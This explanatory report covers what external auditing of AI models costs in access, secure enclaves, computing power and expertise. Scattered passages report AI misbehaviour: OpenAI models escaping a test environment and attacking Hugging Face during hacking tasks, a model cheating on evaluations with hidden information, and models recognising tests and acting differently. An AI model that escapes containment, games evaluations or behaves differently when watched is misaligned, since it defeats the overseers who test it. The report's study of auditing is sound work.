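The lag between open-weight and closed models is the easiest of these to measure. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index and calculates how long ago a closed model reached the score of today's best open-weight model. The average lag since January 2026 has been four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. Any single comparison is uncertain. The plausible range for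 Kimi K2.6's score, for instance, is 148 to 159.

The four-month lag may understate the difference. The average gap in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar pattern using a different index. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months older, but it scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

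The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning on furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosts for Chinese models to keep their questions secret, and those hosts may run the models less well than the developers do.

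If open-weight models really are four to eight months behind closed ones, the lag matters little to a research project, which can easily take that long. But anyone who has to judge a new closed model before its release will have no equally capable open-weight model to study instead. By the time one exists, the developer will probably have moved on to another model.

Researchers often study models that are much less capable than the best open-weight ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on interpretability. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Better open-weight models were available, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think they went unused partly because of the engineering needed to run them. The survey is now old, but researchers still use older models. The *AuditBench*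 comparison of 2026 used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released in December 2024. One advantage of older models is that other researchers have already built tools for them.

Two models can score equally and still differ inside. Most large language models share a basic design, but developers of closed models keep much of the architecture, training data and safeguards secret, so outsiders cannot check how similar these models are to open-weight ones. The best evidence that they are similar is indirect. Casper and colleagues described attacks that researchers developed on open-weight models and that also worked on closed ones. These attacks would probably have failed if the two kinds of model had little in common.

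Whether a finding carries over to another model depends on the kind of finding. The three activations in layer 16 are specific to Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher who changed the activations with the same numbers in another model would have no reason to expect "lie". Broader structure seems to carry over better. The reference atlas in the previous section relied on features that several open-weight models share, and it worked, though only on small models.

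Anyone can train a probe on any model whose activations they can read, but it is harder to predict how well the probe will work. In the lie-detection experiments of Goyal and colleagues, the value of deeper access differed even among four open-weight models, and a closed model several times larger might differ more. Developers could test this by repeating published experiments on their own models, and they could release the results without giving outsiders access.

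Open-weight models are therefore good enough for developing and comparing methods, but much less useful for judging a particular closed model. They are also worth auditing for their own sake. Brundage and colleagues count any model no more than a year behind the best as a frontier model, and the leading open-weight models meet that definition. If the bank moved its assistant to one of them, it could inspect the model its customers use and would no longer need findings to transfer from one model to another. However, the assistant would be somewhat less capable, and the bank would take on the work of running it.

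### Why developers keep their weights to themselves

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why evaluators struggle to obtain weights: the money invested in the model, its intellectual property, and the harm someone could do with it. Half of the team works at Google, so this is partly a developer's own account.

Theft is a serious worry because a model is only a file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The thief gets the result of the training without paying for it, and the developer cannot get the copy back. A competitor could also learn trade secrets from the weights, such as the size and arrangement of the layers, or use the weights as the starting point for its own model.

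The misuse argument against releasing weights is that a developer who sells access can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts, whereas someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing and use it without oversight. Open-weight models already have capabilities that could be misused. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

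That is a strong reason not to publish the weights of a more capable model, but a weaker reason to refuse one copy to an evaluator. A single copy becomes dangerous to the public only if the evaluator misuses or loses it. The damage from a leak would also shrink with time, since open-weight models reach the same level in cyber skills after six or seven months. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms that test their defences. But when a company's accounts leak, the company bears most of the loss, while stolen weights could also hurt people outside the arrangement. A developer can reasonably ask how an evaluator's security compares with its own.

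### Secure rooms and protected hardware

A developer can let outsiders examine a model without giving them a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies show their most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The same arrangement could cover experiments on a model, with auditors working on the developer's machine and taking away only notes and results that the developer had checked.

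A secure room protects the developer, who controls access, but gives auditors little protection because the developer can watch their tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements particularly neglect the evaluators' need for secrecy. If their test questions end up in the next model's training data, which could happen by accident, the test loses its value. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models.

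Protected hardware can keep both sides' material secret. It relies on a secure enclave, a processor with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it. The chip also uses its secret numbers to sign a hash of all the software the enclave is running. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters that software. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects from the public source code and uploads its material only if the two match.

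The developer then uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads its test questions. The enclave runs a piece of code only if both have approved it, sends the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down. Approval is awkward when the code contains secrets. Trask and colleagues let either party hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list of those that cannot send data out of the enclave, such as adding two arrays of numbers.

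This arrangement reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could still work together to break the protection, and the deepest layers of the chip's software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer about them. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but gains no other privilege. An evaluator worried about interruptions would therefore be better off being the one who rents it, though the developer could still refuse to approve the evaluator's code.

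The hash proves which software is running, but an evaluator needs other evidence that the developer uploaded the same weights it uses to serve customers. For example, the evaluator could put some harmless questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the replies.

### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has led the main attempts to use enclaves in this way. In 2024 it ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together. Neither organisation put secrets at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's data.

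With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. Participants found the technical detail difficult and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The outside researcher could still see the model's full architecture, which no developer would accept for a closed model.

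The 2026 pilots used real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies.

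Google DeepMind risked much less with Flash-Lite, a lightweight member of the Gemini 2.5 series, than it would with its best model. Even the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, from June 2025, scores about 140 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5. A bigger model would need a cluster of enclaves, and the team behind the 2024 trial had warned that the timing of messages between its processors might leak information about the model. The published accounts of the pilots also come from organisations that took part in them.

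Even so, the pilots mean that a government institute could now test a closed model without revealing what it is looking for. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, single out cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as cases where the questions may be too sensitive to show to a company. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

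For interpretability, the pilots are more useful as a foundation than for their findings. The evaluators sent questions and scored replies, which is black-box work. The design would also allow an evaluator to submit a probe that read the model's activations inside the enclave, provided that the developer approved the code. The 2024 team proposed adding NNsight so that researchers could design an audit without seeing the whole architecture. If a developer agreed to run such a probe, the bank could find out whether its assistant's activations contained the right fee without seeing any weights.

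### What it costs to hold a copy

According to Trask and colleagues, some evaluators receive direct access to closed weights for high-stakes work such as activation probing, but usually only those with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret.

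An organisation that received a model's weights would have to protect them from thieves far better equipped than those a small non-profit usually faces. It would need separate machines with little or no connection to the internet, strict limits on which staff could reach the file, records of every access, and security engineers to maintain all this. It would also have to contain any capable model it ran on its own machines. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and the organisation would take on the same risk. This is difficult even for a government body. In October 2026, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

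Outside security reviews add to the cost. In 2025, Google hired the consultancy NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, its system for processing users' data on protected hardware. The work took ten consultants a total of 100 person-days, or about five months of one person's working time (NCC Group, 2025). That covers only the review, which excluded the underlying platform based on AMD's secure processors. A small evaluator's system would be simpler, but a developer might well insist on a similar review before sending the evaluator any weights, and on another after major changes to the system.

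Shared protected hardware spreads these costs, but someone still has to pay to develop it. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a philanthropic grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves. That is about four-fifths of what METR received in contributions in 2024, so few evaluators could have financed such a project themselves. Once the software exists, an evaluator can rent an enclave for the hours it needs and keep no weights afterwards that could be stolen.

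Unlike an enclave, a copy of the weights lets an evaluator investigate an unexpected result without submitting each new piece of code for approval, and repeat an experiment if the developer disputes the finding. An evaluator negotiating for weights should therefore check when the contract would require it to delete them. If the developer can demand deletion at any time, the evaluator pays to secure the copy but may lose it just when it needs to check a result.

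## Computing power and its cost

The cost of computing power depends mainly on who runs the model. If the bank tests its current assistant, the developer runs the model and charges by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the bank switches to an open-weight model, it pays for machines, usually by the hour for each GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of processor that runs most AI models. Training interpretability tools on a model's activations takes more GPU time and a lot of disk space. Extra computing power can make up for limited access to a model on some questions, but not all.

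### Testing through a developer's paid interface

Ordinary conversations are cheap to test. Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, cost more because the model rereads the growing record of its work at every step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, so an average run took 115,000 tokens and cost $1.84. At the same average price of $16 per million tokens, the bank's 30,000 test conversations would cost about $960 if each took 2,000 tokens. Grading them with a second model would cost extra.

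Paying for more computation does not always give a better measurement. Kapoor and Stroebl found that setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of their runs.

Testing costs rise quickly when testers want to know the most a model can do. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI gave five models 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Nearly every attempt used up its budget, so Astra's run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000. Nearly all of that money went on failed attempts, since the successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each.

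An evaluator testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has the same difficulty. Each failed attempt costs the full budget and shows only that the model did not succeed for that amount. Astra failed on one of the mathematical problems with $300 and solved it in a later attempt for $617. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from a single release by OpenAI. A report that a model cannot do something should therefore state how much the testers spent trying.

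The cost of testing the best AI models can rise even as the price of a given level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this price falls by a factor of almost 32 a year for the more capable models and about 1.7 for the weakest. At the faster rate, a test that cost $40,000 would cost $1,250 a year later, but only for a model no better than the original, and auditors usually have to test the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, on some benchmarks, much of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. Newer models often do more computation for each answer, and evaluators set longer tasks once the old ones become too easy.

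Buying hardware does not reduce this bill, because the evaluator cannot run a closed model on its own machines. The evaluator could ask the developer for free credits, but this would make it somewhat less independent.

### Running an open-weight model

The first requirement is enough memory to hold the model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many cloud companies rent out, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two H100s, and more if it has to handle many long conversations at once.

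Storing each weight in one byte rather than two cuts the memory requirement in half. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) lists Llama 3.3 70B in this format as running on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, at a hardware cost of $15,000. Kimi K2, a far larger open-weight model, needs 16 A100s, which cost $240,000. The smaller format is usually good enough for testing a model's replies, but rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, so an interpretability researcher would have to check that a finding also holds for the version in use.

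According to the paper, Llama 3.3 70B generates 190 tokens a second on that single GPU. If the bank's 30,000 test conversations each required 1,000 tokens of replies, they would take about 44 hours. The actual time would probably be shorter, because a well-run server answers many conversations at once and so generates many more tokens a second on the same GPU. Even at 44 hours, the bank could finish its test in a weekend for less than $200 in rent.

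Whether running a model oneself is cheaper than using a paid interface depends on how busy the machines are. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares the monthly cost of one programmer's heavy use of coding agents. The paid interface cost $8,785. Four of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs reserved for that programmer would have cost $10,752, but a share of a larger cluster, charged for 160 working hours, cost $2,560. The reserved GPUs cost more because their price includes nights and weekends. An evaluator that tests intensively for a week before each release and then writes its report would similarly leave its own machines idle.

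### One sparse autoencoder, step by step

Suppose a university group wants to train one sparse autoencoder on one layer of a 70-billion-weight model. The layer produces 8,192 activations for each token. The group uses one billion tokens of text and a dictionary of 262,144 features, about the size that *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends for most users.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
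| Load the model | 70 billion weights × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Store the layer's activations | 1 billion tokens × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 16.4 TB |
| Produce the activations | 2 × 70 billion weights × 1 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Size the autoencoder | 2 × 8,192 × 262,144 | 4.3 billion weights |
| Train the autoencoder | 6 × 4.3 billion weights × 1 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations |
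| Speed of one H100 | 10¹⁵ operations a second × 40% | 4 × 10¹⁴ a second |
| Time to produce the activations | 1.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 | 97 GPU-hours |
| Time to train the autoencoder | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 | 18 GPU-hours |
| Rent | 115 GPU-hours × $4.50 | About $520 |

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to calculate how to change every weight. The autoencoder has two sets of weights, one that turns activations into features and one that turns features back into activations.

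The 40% is an assumption. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at this precision, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that 40% is realistic. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports training a smaller autoencoder at 50.8% of the chips' theoretical speed. Applying the six-operation rule to the paper's timings gives about 52%, so the rule seems sound too.

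The rent of $4.50 an hour is the price the cloud company Nebius listed in November 2026 (*AI Cloud pricing*). *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on question-answering systems for scientists, gives September prices from providers' pages of $1.99 to $3.49 an hour for an H100 at RunPod, a specialist provider, and $6.98 at Microsoft Azure. At those prices, the same autoencoder would cost between $230 and $800.

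Five-sixths of the GPU time goes on producing the activations, before any training begins. The group could reduce this by choosing a layer halfway through the model and stopping the calculation there. It could also record several layers in the same run, which would add little GPU time but 16.4 TB of data for each extra layer.

The estimate leaves out storage. At Nebius's prices, keeping 16.4 TB costs about $224 a month on the standard service and $1,220 on a faster shared disk. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. The advantage is smaller for a group that pays list prices, which are presumably much higher than what Google pays to use its own disks. Such a group would pay about $440 to produce the activations again and $75 to store them for ten days on the standard service. Storing them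 for two months would cost about as much as producing them again.

Slow disks can also waste GPU time. Training on eight H100s would take the group just over two hours, but only if the disks delivered about two gigabytes per second. Lieberum and colleagues had to build a system to avoid such delays by letting several training jobs share the same data.

Some runs will also fail, and the group must try several settings for how many features the autoencoder may use at once. Someone then has to name the features, usually with another language model. Even at one cent each, naming all 262,144 would cost about $2,600, five times as much as the GPU time.

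One billion tokens is also rather few. Lieberum and colleagues used eight billion for most sizes of autoencoder, and using that many would bring the GPU bill to about $4,100. They also trained autoencoders at three points in each layer. Covering the 80 layers of a model such as Llama 3.3 70B in the same way would take 240 autoencoders and about $158,000 in rent if every run succeeded. A small research grant could therefore pay for a single autoencoder but not a full set.

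### What Google's full sets required

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an attempt to cover whole models with sparse autoencoders. The main release had more than 400 of them for the open-weight Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different limits on active features. Lieberum and colleagues report using computation equal to more than 20% of that used to train GPT-3 and saving about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations.

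Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that would take about 44,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed above, or nearly $200,000 at Nebius's price. Keeping all the activations on Nebius's standard storage for one month would cost another $308,000. An outside group could reduce the storage bill by working through a few layers at a time and deleting the data as it went, but it would then have to produce the activations again whenever it wanted to change an autoencoder.

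Google DeepMind (2025) announced the project's larger successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. The company reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as before, and training over a trillion weights. The tools cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

Part of the extra work came from tools that follow a feature across several layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the operations such a tool needs would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, so covering four layers would take 16 times as much work as covering one. The team kept the growth roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping calculations for inactive features, and saved time by building the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones.

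Anyone can download these tools, so an auditor of a Gemma model does not have to pay for them again. An auditor of another model has to start from scratch, but an auditor of an adapted version of Gemma may not. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the original models' autoencoders and trained them a little further on conversations instead of training new ones, since most of the features carry over. If the bank had adapted Gemma 3 for its assistant, its auditor could try the same method. Sparse autoencoders added so little in *AuditBench* that paying for a full new set would be hard to justify.

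### When owning a GPU costs less than renting one

Let C be the yearly cost of owning a GPU and r the hourly rent for a similar one. A year has 8,760 hours. If the organisation uses its GPU for a fraction u of them, each useful hour costs C ÷ (8,760 × u). Owning and renting cost the same when this equals r, which gives the break-even utilisation:

u* = C ÷ (8,760 × r)

Owning is cheaper above u*. The yearly cost is mostly the purchase price spread over the GPU's useful life, plus repairs, electricity and data-centre space. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar method to estimate the hourly cost of a GPU.

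IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts the price of a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000. The middle of that range is $35,625 per GPU, or $8,906 a year over four years. *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, by CloudRift, a company that sells computing services, allows 4% of the purchase price a year for spare parts, or $1,425 per GPU. It also puts data-centre space and power at about $185 a month per kilowatt. An eight-GPU server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so each GPU's share comes to $2,831 a year. These three costs add up to C = $13,162 a year per GPU, or $1.50 for every hour of the year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, arrived at $1.525 an hour for a fairly inefficient operator that had borrowed at 13% interest.

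At Nebius's rent of $4.50 an hour, u* is 13,162 ÷ (8,760 × 4.50), or 33%. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a quote of $600,000 for a server with eight of the newer B200 GPUs. With a power draw of 14.3 kilowatts for the server, the same method gives a yearly cost of about $25,700 per GPU.

| GPU and supplier | Rent per hour | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100, RunPod's lowest price | $1.99 | 76% |
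| H100, Nebius | $4.50 | 33% |
| H100, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reserved in advance | $5.97 | 25% |
| H100, Microsoft Azure | $6.98 | 22% |
| B200, Nebius | $8.50 | 35% |
| B200, AWS, reserved in advance | $12.36 | 24% |

The AWS price for the H100 is from *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, updated in October 2026. The price for the B200 is from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, as of August.

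A third of the year is a lot for an occasional user. GPUs normally come in servers of eight, and 33% utilisation of one server is about 23,400 GPU-hours a year. The university group would have to repeat its autoencoder experiment some 200 times a year to reach that, and the bank's weekend of test conversations would use far less. A large research team or a government institute that runs experiments every day could easily pass the threshold, although the calculation leaves out the pay of the engineers who look after the machines, which is a larger share of the total cost when there is only one server.

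The result also depends on how long the GPU stays useful. The break-even utilisation at Nebius's rent rises from 33% to 56% if the organisation has to replace its H100s after two years, and falls to 26% if they last six. Recent evidence favours a long life. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found H100 rents had risen by 35% since January 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. However, the firm invests in AI companies, and a few months of scarcity are weak evidence of what an H100 will be worth in 2030.

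Rents have changed direction before. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average H100 rent falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. An organisation that bought H100s in 2023 because renting was expensive would have seen rents fall by more than half within two years. At $2.79 an hour and today's purchase price, buying would break even with renting at 54% utilisation.

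Since then, renters have borne the risk. Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). That increase alone lowered the break-even utilisation from 39% to 33%. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that AWS had raised its price for a server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. By August 2026, AWS was charging $47.76 an hour for the same server in most regions.

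A long contract protects against such rises. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At that price, the customer pays about $20,600 for the year, whether or not the GPU is used. That is cheaper than Nebius's hourly rent for anyone who needs the GPU more than 52% of the time. Owning is cheaper than either, at about $13,200 a year, but the owner has to pay the purchase price up front and keep using the GPU for four years.

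Renters may also find that no GPUs are available. SemiAnalysis reported that GPUs rented by the hour had sold out in early 2026, and that when it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had no capacity left. The firm helps to arrange rentals and sells data on the market, so it benefits if people think GPUs are scarce. But the risk matters to evaluators, who may have only a few days to examine a model before its release. An evaluator could keep one or two servers for urgent work, even if they were little used, and rent more for large projects.

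### Public and donated computing

Some researchers get computing power without paying to rent or buy it. *AquiLLM* reports using a grant-funded allocation on an academic computer and gives commercial prices only for groups without such an allocation. The shared service NDIF is also free.

The UK government promised its AI Security Institute priority access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, when it announced the machine's expansion in 2023. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. In a day, the whole machine provides about 131,000 GPU-hours, three times the estimate for Gemma Scope. The institute shares the machine with many other projects, so it cannot count on getting most of it. Other researchers in Britain can compete for free time on it.

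In the United States, the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme gives researchers credits for time on academic supercomputers. The smallest grants provide up to 400,000 credits and require a short description of the project, while larger ones require a fuller proposal. The computing time per credit varies by machine, so applicants can't know how many GPU-hours they will get until they choose one. The programme is for open research led from American institutions.

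A related scheme, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, adds donations from companies. At its launch in January 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud service. At Azure's current H100 price, Microsoft's credits would buy about 2.9 million GPU-hours, enough for roughly 65 projects the size of Gemma Scope or a great many probes and single autoencoders.

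These schemes are better suited to research on open-weight models than to audits. Applicants may wait weeks for a decision, while a developer's release date can be days away. A university computer with hundreds of users is also a poor place to store a closed model's weights or secret test questions. The bank would probably not qualify for an allocation to check its own product, but it could work with a university that studies the same open-weight model and publishes what it finds.

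## Expertise, and AI agents that do part of the work

Access and computing power give an audit team transcripts and activations, but somebody still has to work out what they mean. This takes several skills, and an organisation can hire out some of them more safely than others. For the bank in the earlier examples, the division might look like this:

| Skill | Use in the bank's audit | Can the bank hire it out? |
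|---|---|---|
| Test design | Turns "deceives customers" into scenarios and rules for grading them | Partly. A contractor can write scenarios, but the bank has to decide what counts as deception |
| Machine-learning engineering | Runs thousands of conversations and repairs the software when it breaks | Yes. The bank can see whether the software works |
| Interpretability | Trains probes and studies activations | Yes, for single projects, though few people can do it |
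| Security | Protects customer data and secret test questions | Reviews, yes. Daily practice, no |
| Subject knowledge | Recognises a false statement about a loan fee | No need, since the bank's own staff have it |
| Audit practice | Sets criteria, keeps records that others can check, words the conclusions | Yes, from accounting and auditing firms |

An evaluator that tests developers' models has to look further for subject knowledge. NPR reported that this knowledge helps outsiders find new ways to probe a model and assess its risks more precisely. Evaluators can also pool their expertise. In October 2024, a group of philanthropic funders committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. According to RAND (2024), the project would combine their expertise in the misuse of AI and in what AI systems can do on their own.

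Security is harder to outsource because, although a consultancy can review an evaluator's systems, the evaluator's own staff handle the passwords and keys every day. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Even engineering may be worth bringing in-house once an organisation needs it constantly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors. In the same period it hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, policy staff and an experienced chief operating officer.

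### Judging when a test has failed

The hardest skill to outsource is judging whether a test measured the right thing. Suppose the bank's testers find no deception in 3,000 conversations, which would normally put the upper limit at one lie in 1,000 conversations. Someone then reads the transcripts and finds 400 in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the customer was probably a tester. Excluding those raises the limit only slightly, to about one in 870. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,600 conversations are valid tests.

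This problem is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research lists it among three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough.

Testers can check in several ways whether an assistant recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. They can replace obviously fake names and account numbers with realistic ones and see whether the assistant's answers change. They can mix test conversations with real ones and ask another language model to tell them apart, since the assistant can probably detect any difference that the other model spots. If they have access to the assistant's activations, they can look for a signal that separates tests from real use, suppress it and run the conversations again. The results need careful interpretation because the answers might change for other reasons, such as the new wording or damage to the model's other abilities.

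Tests also fail when some of their tasks are impossible. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. If the true figure is 40%, a model that scores 60% may have solved every solvable task, and the score alone would lead someone to badly underestimate it.

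High scores can mislead too. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays a report that METR caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by using hidden information. Such problems are likely to grow as evaluators move from testing single models to testing groups of agents working together. Anka Reuel told NPR that this adds many more sources of variation to the result.

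The bank can set the number of conversations a contractor must run, but it can hardly specify in a contract which faults the contractor must notice. It would also struggle to tell a careful report from a careless one if neither described any deception. It therefore needs at least one employee who can read raw transcripts and dispute a contractor's conclusions, even if it outsources the rest.

### Money is easier to find than people

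People with this kind of judgement are scarce. Business Standard reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR had trouble finding researchers, not money. METR's finances support her account. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. By August, METR had raised $71 million in commitments, nearly five times the total for those programmes and more than five times its contributions in 2024.

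METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Even if it paid that much to 50 people, more than it employs full-time, the commitments would cover their salaries for almost three years. METR also has to pay for computing and other costs, and the donors may have spread their money over a longer period, but METR is clearly not small for lack of money. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes as saying that, because of its size, METR struggles to build benchmarks fast enough, to respond to developers' safety claims and to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request.

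Vals AI has found it easier to grow. It raised $40 million from investors in August 2026, and Inc. Russia reported that its revenue had risen eightfold since 2025. It had 25 staff at the time, about triple the number at the start of the year, and planned to hire 10 to 15 more. Writing benchmarks for law or finance takes software engineers and people who know those fields, and such people are probably easier to find than people who can investigate whether a model is hiding something.

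A single large assessment can occupy much of Apollo Research's available talent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which equals two years of one person's time.

Government institutes are larger but generally pay less. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works under federal pay rules that cap most specialists' salaries at just under $200,000. It also started with much less money. Congress provided $10 million for 2024, whereas the British government had put £100 million into its own effort the year before.

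Developers do not always advertise higher salaries than METR. Exame's *OpenAI cria equipe de elite com salários de até US$ 325 mil* (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering salaries of $255,000 to $325,000 on a team that helps business customers write evaluations. But OpenAI also offered shares, which a non-profit cannot do, and these may be worth more than the salary if the company keeps growing.

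Universities are much further behind on pay. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, puts the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, depending on the subject. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim suspects that access attracts academics even more than money does, because they can study the newest models only by working at a developer. If so, evaluators who get deeper access for their staff will also find it easier to recruit.

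### Three researchers, six days and 1,300 transcripts

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident illustrates how limited this capacity is. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days at its offices. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days, or at most 18 working days between the three of them. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the breach.

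The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would help. Shortly beforehand, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

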